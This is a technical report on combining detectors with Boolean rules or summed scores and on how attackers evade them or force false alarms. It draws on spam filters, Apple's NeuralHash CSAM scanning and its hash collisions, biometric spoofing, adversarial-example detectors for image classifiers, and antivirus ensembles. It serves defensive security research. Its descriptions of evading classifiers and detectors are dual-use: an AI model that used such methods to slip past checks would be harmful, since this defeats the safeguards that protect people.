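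By the weighted sum, evading the three detectors that take 2, 5 and 9 edits requires 16 edits under OR. Evading two equally hard detectors takes twice as much effort as evading one by this measure, and 1.41 times as much by straight-line distance. The weighted sum seems the better fit for a spammer, who makes edits one at a time, and Nelson and colleagues consider it a natural measure for e-mail. It assumes that the edits are compatible. If a message with all 16 edits no longer sells anything, evasion is harder or impossible.

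How often an attacker can evade all the detectors at once in practice, within the attacker's limits, has to be measured. Perdomo and Singer point out that for any limit on the size of the change, one can construct a set of classifiers such that no single change within that limit can fool them all. In their experiments on image classifiers, however, there was often a change that did.

### Forcing a false alarm

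To force a false alarm, an attacker changes an input that passes until it raises an alarm. Let Aᵢ be the set of inputs available to this attacker that set off detector i. An OR system raises an alarm on the union of these sets, and an AND system only on their intersection, so the proofs above apply with the two rules swapped. Under OR, the smallest change that forces a false alarm is exactly the smallest change that sets off the most easily triggered detector. Under AND, it is at least as large as the smallest change that sets off the least easily triggered one. For a harmless input at distance d from each of two linear boundaries, the smallest change under AND is again d / cos(θ/2).

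An aluminium can would be enough for a trespasser to set off a microwave-and-infrared unit wired for OR, because it triggers the microwave sensor. If the unit were wired for AND, the trespasser would also need something warm to trigger the infrared sensor.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021) discusses why someone would set off a detector on purpose. The paper is about client-side scanning, in which software on people's own phones and computers searches for forbidden material. One motive is to get a particular person reported. People already harass journalists by sending them illegal images and then reporting them to the authorities, and automatic reporting might let attackers do this on a larger scale. Another motive is to raise so many false alarms that nobody can deal with the real ones, which the paper describes as a standard way to disable alarm systems.

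Flooding gives an evader a second way past an OR system. The bound on evasion effort assumes that the system stays on and that someone responds to its alarms. If enough false alarms lead the operator to switch off a detector, the evader may only need to trigger the easiest false alarm many times.

### Rules between AND and OR

Under a k-of-n rule, an input passes if at most k − 1 detectors fire. An attacker whose input sets off all n detectors has to get past n − k + 1 of them. An attacker who starts from an input that sets off none has to trigger k. The two numbers always add up to n + 1:

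(n − k + 1) + k = n + 1

The table shows the options for five detectors. In the last column, we assume that the detectors use different features, that evading them separately takes 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 units of effort, and that the effort adds up when an attacker evades several. The attacker then evades as many of the easiest detectors as the rule requires.

| Alarms needed (k) | Detectors an evader must defeat | Detectors needed to force a false alarm | Example evasion cost |
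| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (OR) | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 (AND) | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The total effort needed falls faster than the number of detectors the attacker must evade, because the attacker drops the hardest one first. When detectors share features, the total is no longer the sum of the efforts needed to evade each one alone, but it is still at least the (n − k + 1)th smallest of them. In the 3-of-5 example, that minimum is 4.

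An operator can also choose how many detectors each type of attacker must defeat, then work out the rule. To make evaders defeat three detectors and false-alarm attackers trigger two, the system needs 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 detectors and a 2-of-4 rule.

If an extra detector firing never cancels an alarm, no rule for combining n detectors can raise the total of two numbers above n + 1: the minimum number that must fire to raise an alarm, and the number an evader must defeat. Suppose at least p detectors must fire to raise an alarm. If the evader gets past any n − p + 1 detectors, only p − 1 can still fire, which is too few. The evader therefore never has to defeat more than n − p + 1, so the total is at most n + 1.

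Some rules fall short of it. In the reactor logic described earlier, (A1 OR A2) AND (B1 OR B2), an attacker can prevent a shutdown by defeating both switches in one channel, or force one by triggering one switch in each channel. Either attack takes two switches. Under a 2-of-4 rule, preventing a shutdown would take three switches and forcing one would take two. However, resistance to sabotage was not the advantage claimed for the reactor arrangement.

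A voting system is harder to prove safe than an OR system. For a majority vote, Jonas and Evans had to show that more than half of the models were individually robust on the same image. They found this method almost useless with many models, which is unsurprising because they had deliberately trained each model to resist only some kinds of misreading.

These counts assume that the attacker has to defeat each detector separately. Three detectors may amount to one if the same change gets past them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested three detectors for manipulated images under an OR rule and found that images that fooled one detector often fooled the others.

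### Apple's second hash

In August 2021, Apple proposed a system to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in pictures people upload to iCloud Photos. The design included an AND step meant specifically to stop attackers from forcing false alarms.

Apple's *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) describes the design. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its *perceptual hash*, a short fingerprint that should stay the same if someone resizes or crops the picture. It would compare this hash, which Apple called NeuralHash, with an encrypted list of hashes of known CSAM. The phone could not determine whether the hashes matched. Apple's servers could read an account's matches only after their number exceeded a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30.

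The threshold of 30 matches protected users from being flagged by accident. Apple had compared 100 million harmless photographs with the list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much higher false-match rate, one in a million, and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

That calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks. An attacker who can make one harmless picture match an entry on the list can presumably make 30 the same way and send them all to the same victim, so a threshold on the number of matches gives little protection.

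Apple therefore added another check. Once an account exceeded the threshold, the servers would compare low-resolution copies of the matching pictures with the known material, using a second, independent perceptual hash. Apple wrote that this was to reject harmless pictures "adversarially perturbed to cause false NeuralHash matches". Human reviewers would see the copies only if the second hash confirmed the match, and only they could disable the account and report its owner.

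According to Abelson and colleagues, Apple intended to keep the second hash secret and run it only on its own servers. Apple could not keep NeuralHash secret this way. As the blog Educated Guesswork noted, attackers might recover the algorithm from the software on the phone, and outsiders had to be able to recover it too if they were to verify the system as Apple had promised.

On 18 August 2021, a developer announced that he had extracted NeuralHash from iOS 14.3, and another user soon produced two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the version it would use for CSAM detection (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). According to Abelson and colleagues, within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made several images that matched the hash of a chosen picture and had released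 a tool for making more.

Under Apple's design, such images could have gotten someone reported only if they also matched under a hash that the attacker could not examine and then looked like abuse material to a reviewer.

The second hash did not make evasion harder. A distributor of real CSAM only had to alter a picture until NeuralHash no longer matched it, or turn off iCloud Photos to avoid the check entirely. Abelson and colleagues cite a study of perceptual hashes in which nearly imperceptible changes hid 99.9 percent of the images. They also cite other researchers' suggestion that adding more hashes on the server could make evasion harder, and write that Apple claimed it would follow this strategy. But the strategy needs an OR rule, where a match on any hash counts. In Apple's document, the second hash examines only pictures that NeuralHash has already matched, so it can't catch any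 that NeuralHash missed.

Apple used the same logic to build the list, adding a hash only if at least two child-safety organizations under different governments had submitted it. A government that wanted to search for other material, such as a protest photograph, would have to get it into two databases, but known CSAM in only one would go undetected. Abelson and colleagues objected that governments can collude and asked what Apple would do with a list submitted by Russia and Belarus. If one government can influence both organizations, the second submission adds little protection.

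Apple never deployed the system. It postponed the launch in September 2021 amid warnings from privacy groups that the technology could be used to look for other kinds of content (Fortune, 2021). It abandoned the plan in December 2022 (CNN, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*, 2022). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, later wrote in a letter that the company had found no practical way to build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023).

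The second hash was therefore never tested against real attackers, and outside researchers couldn't test it because it was secret. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel have since found different, unaltered photographs of faces with identical NeuralHash values. They found them after computing about 65,000 hashes, when a good hash of that length should require about 280 trillion. Finding any two pictures that match each other is much easier than matching a particular entry on a list, so this doesn't show that an attacker could have framed anyone. They also found near-matches in PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash with a quite different design, after a similar number of attempts.

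## Boolean rules against summed scores

AND, OR and k-of-n are *Boolean rules*, which use only each detector's yes or no. The score sum caught more attacks than AND or OR in the two-score example, but attackers can exploit it, because a very low score from one detector can cancel a high score from the other. For example, an attack that scores 5 on one detector and −1 on the other has a total of 4, which is below the sum's threshold of 4.37, so it passes. Under OR, the score of 5 raises an alarm whatever the other detector's score.

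Padding spam with innocent words works this way against a text classifier that adds up the evidence from every word.

### The two-score example under attack

We keep the earlier thresholds, which hold false positives at 0.1 percent, and malicious inputs still score 4 on average on each detector. Suppose an attacker can lower one detector's score without limit but can't affect the other. AND then detects nothing, because it requires both scores to exceed their thresholds. The sum also detects nothing, because the attacker can bring any total below its threshold of 4.37. OR can still raise an alarm when the unaffected score exceeds its threshold of 3.29. This happens with probability Φ(4 − 3.29), so OR detects about 76 percent of these attacks.

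Few attackers have that much control over a score. A weaker attacker might only make one score look like a harmless input's, with a mean of 0. OR still detects 76 percent of these attacks. The summed score now has a mean of 4, so summing detects Φ((4 − 4.37)/1.414), or about 40 percent. AND detects only about 3 percent, because the disguised score rarely exceeds 1.86.

The order changes if the attacker can influence both scores but only slightly. Take the average malicious input, which scores 4 on both detectors, and measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the nearest pair of scores that passes:

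- Under OR, both scores have to fall to 3.29, a distance of √2 × 0.71 = 1.00.
- Under AND, one score has to fall to 1.86, a distance of 2.14.
- Under the sum, the total has to fall from 8 to 4.37. The shortest way is to lower both scores equally, a distance of 3.63/√2 = 2.57.

OR is the easiest to evade here, even though the attacker has to get past both detectors. OR is guaranteed to be at least as hard to evade as AND only when both use the same thresholds, and here OR's are much stricter. These distances are for the average input, but the ranking is the same if the attacker shifts every malicious input by 1.00 in the most useful direction. OR then detects 75 percent of attacks, AND about 85 percent and the sum 94 percent.

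The ranking also depends on how well the detectors separate malicious inputs from harmless ones. If the malicious mean is m on both scores, the distances are

√2 × (m − 3.29) for OR, m − 1.86 for AND, and √2 × m − 3.09 for the sum.

OR overtakes AND only when m exceeds about 6.75, and it never overtakes the sum, which stays about 1.56 ahead. Loosening the false-positive budget to 5 percent helps OR, which then overtakes AND once m exceeds about 4.84. When m is 4, the looser budget also raises the share of attacks OR detects from 76 to 98 percent against someone who fully controls one score. So it makes little sense to call one of these rules the most robust without saying what the attacker can change and how many false positives the operator will accept.

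This is consistent with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under which no rule could beat the sum in this example as long as malicious scores follow the stated normal distribution. An attacker who manipulates a score breaks that assumption. Under the likelihood ratio, a score of −50 is overwhelming evidence that an input is harmless, because such a score would be even rarer among ordinary attacks than among harmless inputs. In practice, neither group would ever produce it, so tampering is the likelier explanation.

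### Clipped scores

One compromise is to *clip* the scores before adding them. The operator sets a floor and raises any score below it to the floor. This limits how much any one detector can reduce the total.

With a floor of 1, for example, the threshold on the total has to rise from 4.37 to about 4.53 to keep false positives at 0.1 percent. If an attacker drives one score down to −50, that score still counts as 1, so the total reaches the threshold whenever the other detector's score is at least 3.53. This happens in about 68 percent of attacks. The table compares two floors with the unclipped rules.

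| Rule | Detection, no attack | One score looks harmless | One score as low as the attacker likes | Distance for the average input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | 94.3% | 76% | 76% | 1.00 |
| AND | 96.8% | 3% | 0% | 2.14 |
| Sum | 99.5% | 40% | 0% | 2.57 |
| Sum, floor of 0 | 99.5% | 50% | 35% | 2.57 |
| Sum, floor of 1 | 99.3% | 70% | 68% | 2.45 |

In this example, clipping at 1 gives most of OR's protection against the attacker who controls one score, and it barely reduces ordinary detection. The floor of 0 has almost no effect on ordinary detection because untampered malicious scores are rarely that low. With detectors that separate the two groups less well, a useful floor would change more untampered scores, and clipping would reduce detection more.

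Raising the floor further moves the sum towards OR. With a floor of 3.29 and a threshold of 6.58, the total exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one score exceeds 3.29, which is the OR rule. A ceiling on the scores has the opposite effect. If every score above 1.86 counts as 1.86 and the threshold is 3.72, both detectors have to reach 1.86, which is the AND rule. A ceiling helps against forced false alarms because an attacker can't set off the system by driving up a single score.

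The likelihood ratio suggests where to put the floor. For one score x in the example, the ratio is exp(4x − 8), which approaches zero as x falls. Suppose the operator expects a share ε of attackers to disguise this score so that it looks harmless. The ratio then becomes

(1 − ε) × exp(4x − 8) + ε

and it can never fall below ε, however low the score. A floor of 1 limits the ratio to exp(−4), or about 0.018, so it roughly corresponds to expecting 2 percent of attackers to disguise that score.

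Other methods can keep one measurement from deciding the outcome. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) examined whether averaging many linear spam classifiers, each trained on a random sample of the messages or features, makes a filter more robust by spreading its weights more evenly. A detector can also flag scores that are unusually low as well as those that are unusually high. In the example, a harmless score falls below −3.29 only about once in 2,000 inputs, so flagging such scores would add few false alarms. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) took a related approach to spam and malware, combining ordinary classifiers with ones that learn the normal range of a single class, so that the accepted region fits more tightly around legitimate inputs. It reported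 better security against evasion without a significant loss of accuracy.

### One spam classifier or several joined by OR

The 2009 spam-filter study by Biggio and colleagues is the most direct experimental comparison of a single summed score with an OR system. They used the outputs of SpamAssassin's tests as features and ran the experiment on the TREC 2007 corpus described earlier, which contains 75,419 messages. Of the tests, 549 matched at least one message.

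Their single classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each test and compares the weighted total with a threshold. For the OR systems, they divided the tests at random among two or ten smaller linear classifiers, so that no two shared a test. They then added SpamAssassin's text classifier to each system, for totals of 3 and 11 classifiers.

In their model, the spammer can switch off tests that a message matches but gains nothing by matching more, because no test has a negative weight. The attack therefore relies on a few heavily weighted tests carrying most of the total, not on one score cancelling another. Suppose a message matches four tests with weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a single classifier has a threshold of 5. Switching off the heaviest test lowers the total from 7 to 4, and the message passes. Suppose instead that the tests with weights 3 and 1 are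 in one classifier with a threshold of 3, and those with weights 2 and 1 are in another with a threshold of 2. Switching off the heaviest test now stops only the first classifier from flagging the message, so the spammer has to switch off a test in the second as well.

Biggio and colleagues trained each classifier on 2,000 messages, tested the systems on 55,419 others and repeated the experiment five times with different training samples. Without an attack, the single classifier caught slightly more spam and had fewer false positives than the two OR systems. When the spammer could switch off one test per message, the single classifier missed about 70 percent of spam, while the OR systems missed about 35 to 45 percent. On average, the spammer had to switch off up to twice as many tests to evade an OR system as to evade the single classifier.

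The gain came with lower ordinary accuracy. On a combined error that counted a false positive 100 times as much as a missed spam message, the single classifier did two to three times better than the OR systems. The researchers had tried to limit the OR systems' false positives by training their linear classifiers with a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, and by discarding any random division of the tests that gave more than 1 percent false positives on the training messages.

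The evasion results are hard to interpret because the OR systems raised more false alarms than the single classifier, and a single classifier with a lower threshold would also have been harder to evade. The experiment doesn't show how much of OR's advantage would remain at equal false-positive rates. In the two-score example, OR did worse than the sum against small changes when both met the same false-positive budget.

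The researchers also simulated the attacks by changing a feature from 1 to 0 rather than rewriting an e-mail. They assumed that the spammer could evade any test with the same effort. The OR system might do even better than in the experiment if the tests that are easy to evade in practice were all in the same classifier, and worse if every classifier depended on easy tests.

A separate experiment in the same chapter kept SpamAssassin's score sum but added tests to it. The researchers used 619 tests and introduced them in six groups, starting with 119 and adding 100 at a time. The spammer's cost was the amount by which the scores had to fall, so evading the filter cost at least

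s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − t

where the s are the scores of the individual tests and t is the threshold. The simulated spammer gained either 1 or 5 points for each message that got through, and left a message alone if evasion would cost more than that.

Adding tests generally made the filter more effective, except when the number rose from 419 to 519. It also made evasion less profitable, because some messages scored so far above the threshold that adjusting them wasn't worth the effort. The new tests caught most messages that the spammer had adjusted to evade the previous version. With the larger sets, a spammer who used an outdated strategy did worse than one who hadn't tried to evade the filter. Adding tests can therefore make a summed score harder to evade, provided that the new tests add points to malicious messages and the threshold stays the same. Here too, the simulated spammer could lower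 any score at will, which favoured the attacker.

### Faking one biometric trait

Biometric systems that check several traits face a similar problem. Many *fuse* the match scores into one number, so a very good match on one trait can make up for a poor match on another. An impostor may then need to fake only a fingerprint while presenting their own face. As before, a refusal counts as an alarm.

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, studied what happens when an impostor successfully fakes one trait, and proposed two fusion rules to limit the damage. Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009), in *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, tested the same kinds of rule on a face-and-fingerprint system. They created "virtual users" by pairing faces from one database with fingerprints from another, trained the rules on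 40 of them and tested on 60, and repeated this ten times. To simulate a perfect fake face, they combined a real image of the victim's face with the impostor's fingerprint.

Each rule's threshold was set to accept 0.1 percent of impostors who faked nothing. With the simulated fake face, the ordinary likelihood-ratio rule accepted 42.99 percent of impostors. A fuzzy-logic rule, which combines the scores through hand-written guidelines, accepted 4.71 percent, and an "extended" likelihood ratio that allows for fakes accepted 4.33 percent.

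The extended ratio works much like a clipped score. It assumes that 1 percent of impostors try to fake something, with equal chances of targeting the face, the fingerprint or both. It also assumes that fake faces fail 30 percent of the time and fake fingerprints 70 percent. Under these assumptions, the share of impostors who succeed with a fake face but not with a fake fingerprint is

(0.01/3) × 0.7 × 1.7 ≈ 0.4 percent

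In biometrics, the likelihood ratio usually compares genuine users with impostors, so a high ratio favours acceptance. The ordinary ratio doesn't limit how much a match on one trait can raise the combined ratio. Under a rule that allows for faked traits, even a perfect face match can multiply the fingerprint's ratio by at most 1/0.004, or about 250. The limit for a fingerprint match is about 770, because the rule assumes that fingerprints are harder to fake.

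In this comparison, however, Ling and colleagues fixed the share of ordinary impostors that each rule accepted, but not the share of genuine users it rejected. The ordinary ratio and a weighted sum performed best without fakes, so some of the extra security may have come from rejecting more genuine users.

Other researchers found the same weakness in other systems. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, reported that faking just the face or just the fingerprint dramatically increased false acceptances. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010), in *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, proposed a way to assess systems when an impostor fakes only some traits, and applied it to face, iris and fingerprint scores. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues found a face-and-iris system highly vulnerable under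 every fusion rule they tried, but they used an indirect attack, which targets the system's internals instead of showing a fake to the sensor.

Early experiments on fake traits usually assumed that a fake scores exactly like the genuine trait. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues tested how good a fake has to be in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*. They used real match scores from 517 people and simulated fakes whose scores lay between those of impostors and genuine users. One system accepted 1 percent of ordinary impostors, but more than half of impostors with fake fingerprints once the mean and spread of the fake scores had moved just over 15 percent of the way towards those of genuine users. A mediocre fake may therefore be enough to fool a system whose fusion rule relies heavily on one accurate matcher.

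### What happened with real fakes

In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) found that the scores of actual fakes nearly always fell between those of impostors and genuine users, but the quality of the fakes varied widely. They modelled each fake score as a random mixture of a genuine and an impostor score and calculated how often the genuine score would have the greater weight. For fingerprints, this was 36 percent for the group that included latex fakes and 0.3 percent for the group that included alginate. For two sets of face photographs taken with the victim's cooperation, it was 90 and 99 percent. For wearable masks and photographs taken without the victim's cooperation, it was near zero.

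They then compared ten fusion rules on newer fakes that they hadn't used to build the model. The fingerprints came from 500 fingers of 50 people and the faces from 50 other people, again paired at random. Every rule had to keep false rejections at 2 percent, which this report calls a false-positive budget. The table shows the average share of impostors that six of the rules accepted over 25 runs.

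| Fusion rule | No fakes | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Minimum (OR on alarms) | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Classifier trained on simulated fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

The Minimum rule uses only the lowest match score, so it accepts a visitor only if every trait matches well enough. The argument that an impostor would have to fake every trait is based on this design, but the rule did worst overall. If half of the impostors faked nothing and a quarter used each of the two kinds of fake, it would accept 17.6 percent of them, compared with 7.1 percent for the product rule. It also did worst in simulations with strong fakes of either trait.

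Biggio and colleagues explain this by the limit on false rejections. Under the Minimum rule, the system rejects a genuine user for one poor match, so it must lower its match threshold until it rejects only 2 percent of genuine users. The lower threshold also makes it easier for impostors to pass with their own traits. In the two-score example, OR needed stricter alarm thresholds for the same reason, but the remaining detector was still accurate enough to catch 76 percent of attacks. In the biometric system, an impostor with a convincing fake fingerprint had to beat only the face matcher, the less accurate of the two.

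The test may be somewhat unfair to OR, because the Minimum rule applies the same threshold to both matchers. Separate thresholds could have required a closer fingerprint match and allowed a looser face match. The results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for the Minimum rule with fake fingerprints was 25.6 percentage points, so small differences between rules mean little. None of the ten rules accepted a visitor on any single match, so the experiment doesn't show how AND on alarms would have compared.

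The extended likelihood ratio did worse than the ordinary one against actual fake fingerprints, although it had done far better in the 2009 simulation. The two tests differ in several ways, including which error rate they held constant. The extended ratio also assumes that a successful fake scores exactly like a genuine trait, and most of these fakes didn't. The classifier trained on more realistic simulated fakes did best against fake fingerprints and worst against fake faces, so even a rule designed to resist attacks can protect one trait much better than another.

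## Why detectors fail together

Two independent detectors that each miss 10 percent of attacks miss only 1 percent when combined with an OR rule. Real detectors seldom do this well, because some attacks are hard for all of them. For example, new malware is at first unfamiliar to every antivirus company.

### The cost of uneven difficulty

Let q(x) be the probability that a detector misses attack x. A fixed detector usually gives the same answer to the same input, so this probability stands for what we don't know in advance, such as how a training run turned out or how busy the network was. Suppose two detectors have the same q for every attack, and their misses on any one attack are independent. Both then miss attack x with probability q(x)². Averaging over all attacks gives

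P(both miss) = mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

Eckhardt and Lee developed this model for separately written versions of the same program. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applied it to intrusion detectors. The first term is the value expected if the detectors fail independently. The second is a penalty for some attacks being harder to detect than others, and it is zero only if q is the same for every attack.

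If q is 0.1 for every attack, 1 percent of attacks get past both detectors. If q is 1 for a tenth of attacks and 0 for the rest, each detector still misses 10 percent, but the variance of q is 0.09. The joint miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.09, or 10 percent, so the second detector catches nothing that the first one misses. The table adds a milder case and results for five detectors.

| Chance that a detector misses an attack | One misses | Two miss | Five miss | Five miss, if the attacker sends only the hardest tenth |
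| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% for every attack | 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 55% for a tenth of attacks, 5% for the rest | 10% | 3.25% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100% for a tenth of attacks, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Even in the milder case, five detectors miss about 500 times as many attacks as independence predicts.

The last column matters most against an adaptive attacker. Littlewood and Strigini defend using probability in security, arguing that defenders can't know what even a deliberate attacker will do next. But the formula weights each attack by how often it arrives, and attackers control that. An attacker who can find inputs with a high q will send only those.

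The same formula applies to harmless inputs, with the chance of a false alarm in place of q, but here correlated mistakes make AND worse. If two detectors each flag 1 percent of harmless inputs, AND flags 0.01 percent when their mistakes are independent and 1 percent when they flag the same inputs.

### Detectors with different weak spots

Two detectors may also find different attacks hard. If A and B miss shares Q_A and Q_B of all attacks, the general formula is

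P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance of q_A and q_B

The covariance is positive if B tends to miss the attacks that A misses, and negative if B tends to catch them.

Suppose half of all attacks are of type 1 and half of type 2, and detector A misses 18 percent of type 1 and 2 percent of type 2. Suppose also that A's and B's misses are independent within each type. If B has the same miss rates as A, 1.64 percent of attacks get past both detectors. If B instead misses 2 percent of type 1 and 18 percent of type 2, only 0.36 percent get past both, which is less than the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. B misses 10 percent of attacks overall in either case, so a buyer who sees only average detection rates can't tell which pair is better. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair.

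Mistakes may overlap within a type as well. Even then, two detectors can't both miss more attacks of a type than the better one misses alone, so

P(both miss) ≤ sum over types of (share of attacks × lower of the two miss rates)

For the complementary pair, this limit is 2 percent, a fifth of what either detector misses alone. It also holds if the attacker chooses the type of attack, because for each type, one of the detectors misses only 2 percent of attacks. It no longer holds if the attacker can find the specific attacks that both detectors miss.

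Littlewood and Strigini therefore want testers to publish miss rates by type of attack and by conditions such as network load. They also distinguish between separating detectors and choosing ones with different weaknesses. Running two detectors on separate computers prevents a crash in one from disabling the other, but both still receive the same attacks. In the Eckhardt and Lee model, receiving the same attacks is enough to make their failures positively correlated. In some experiments with separately written software, the covariance between failures was far larger than the product of the two failure rates.

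### Why attacks transfer

Learned detectors often share weaknesses because people build them in similar ways. Two detectors trained on the same examples tend to learn the same patterns. If they also use the same features, a single edit can lower both scores. Models from the same family are also likely to have similar decision boundaries when trained on similar data. In the earlier linear example, these similarities make the angle between the two boundaries small, so a change that moves an input across one boundary moves it most of the way across the other.

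*Adversarial Example Defenses* measured the transfer of attacks between three detectors for manipulated photographs, all protecting the same image classifier. The detectors by Gong and colleagues and by Metzen and colleagues were both trained on clean and manipulated images, but the first took the image itself as input and the second took signals from inside the classifier. The detector by Feinman and colleagues checked whether the signals in the classifier's last hidden layer were unusual. The researchers altered images to fool the classifier and one detector, then tested those images on the other two detectors.

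| Images made to fool | Also fool Gong | Also fool Metzen | Also fool Feinman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Attacks transferred unevenly between the detectors. The Feinman detector missed nearly everything that fooled either of the others, so it could add little to an OR system. Of the images made to fool the Metzen detector, 51 percent also fooled Gong and 92 percent also fooled Feinman, so between 43 and 51 percent must have fooled all three. An attacker who targeted only Metzen would therefore have evaded the OR system with that share of the images. These figures are rough because the researchers started with only 100 images and dropped those that the classifier already got wrong.

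### The 2017 ensemble experiments

The transfer test was part of a study of whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. The researchers assumed a white-box attacker and looked for the smallest change that would fool each defence. They measured the size of a change as the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1.

The first defence, *feature squeezing*, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It raises an alarm if any two of the three outputs differ by more than a threshold, which makes it an OR of three comparisons. Its designers chose these two copies because removing colours erases small changes to many pixels, while smoothing erases large changes to a few. The detector was right on 99.74 percent of a test set that was half clean images and half images altered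 by attackers who didn't know about the defence.

The second, an *ensemble of specialists* for handwritten digits, had one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained to distinguish only some of the digits. The idea was that an attacker couldn't fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once, so disagreement among them would expose the attack.

The third was an OR of the three detectors in the transfer table, which nobody had designed to work together.

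| Defence | Images | Change needed without a defence | Against parts alone | Against the whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 (fewer colours), 1.57 (smoothing) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 (fewer colours), 0.205 (smoothing) | 0.601 |
| Specialists | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors under OR | Photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

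The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image. Compared with fooling its stronger part alone, fooling the full squeezing detector required a change 23 percent larger for digits but a smaller change for photographs.

That second result looks impossible, since an extra check can't make evasion easier. One likely reason is that these figures are the smallest changes the researchers found, which may not be the smallest that exist. The two tests also differed slightly, because the test of each part required the squeezed picture to fool the classifier, while the full detector only required the three outputs to be similar.

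Fooling the three detectors together required a change about 60 percent larger than fooling a classifier with no detector. According to the researchers, fooling the strongest detector alone took nearly as large a change, so combining the detectors accounted for little of the increase. They considered a change of 0.18 still imperceptible.

Fooling the specialists required a change 81 percent larger than fooling an ordinary classifier did, the biggest increase for any full defence whose parts were not tested separately. Some of the increase may have come from the attack, which aimed at a randomly chosen wrong digit. When that digit was one people would expect an attacker to confuse with the original, the average change was only 1.86.

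These experiments refute the idea that attackers can't fool several different defences at once, but they don't show that combining detectors never helps. The detectors also weren't set to a common false-positive budget, so the figures don't show which arrangement is best for an operator with a fixed limit on false alarms.

### Antivirus engines

Combining different detectors looks much more effective when the attacks aren't aimed at the combination. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) tested antivirus engines on 1,599 malicious programs that had attacked decoy computers over 178 days in 2008. They submitted each program to 32 engines every day for up to 30 days, so each engine was tested up to 47,970 times. They then removed the six engines that had missed more than 10 percent, because adding almost any second engine would have improved on their results.

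No single engine caught everything, and the best missed 0.027 percent. But under an OR rule, 80 of the 325 possible pairs of the remaining 26 engines missed nothing, as did 52 percent of groups of three and every group of 15.

Even so, the engines' mistakes weren't independent. Ten of the 26 engines missed between 1 and 10 percent, and the other 16 missed less than 1 percent. If misses were independent, a pair could reach a joint miss rate of 0.1 percent only if both engines came from the group of ten. There are 45 such pairs, but Bishop and colleagues found 131 pairs that reached that rate, so at least 86 pairs failed together more often than independence predicts. A few programs could explain this, since a pair would exceed 0.1 percent if both engines missed the same two programs for all 30 days.

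A second engine also helps because companies take different amounts of time to recognize new malware. Under OR, a user is exposed only until the faster company responds. Relying on a single engine is risky even after it detects a program, because some engines later stopped detecting programs they had caught.

The study measured only missed malware, so it doesn't show how many more harmless files a pair would have blocked. It also tested only the part of each product that compares files with known malware. The testing service, VirusTotal, shared the submitted programs with all the antivirus companies, which may have improved detection during the study and made the engines more alike. Nobody had written the malware to evade a particular pair, but an attacker could have tried new versions against both engines until one version evaded both.

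### Different views of network traffic

Detectors that examine the same data can still differ if they use different features. PAYL, a network intrusion detector, learns how often short byte sequences occur in normal traffic and flags packets that don't match this pattern. An attacker can try to evade it with a *polymorphic blending attack*, which disguises the malicious code and adds padding until the byte frequencies look normal.

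Perdisci, Gu and Lee (2006), in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, proposed replacing the single model with several one-class classifiers, which learn the range of normal traffic without examples of attacks. Lecture notes from Stanford explain the method through McPAD, a system that Perdisci and others published in 2009. Each classifier counts pairs of bytes a fixed distance apart. In the sequence ABCD, one classifier counts the neighbouring pairs AB, BC and CD, another skips a byte and counts AC and BD, and a third counts only AD. There are 65,536 possible pairs at each distance, so the system groups them into fewer features before classifying.

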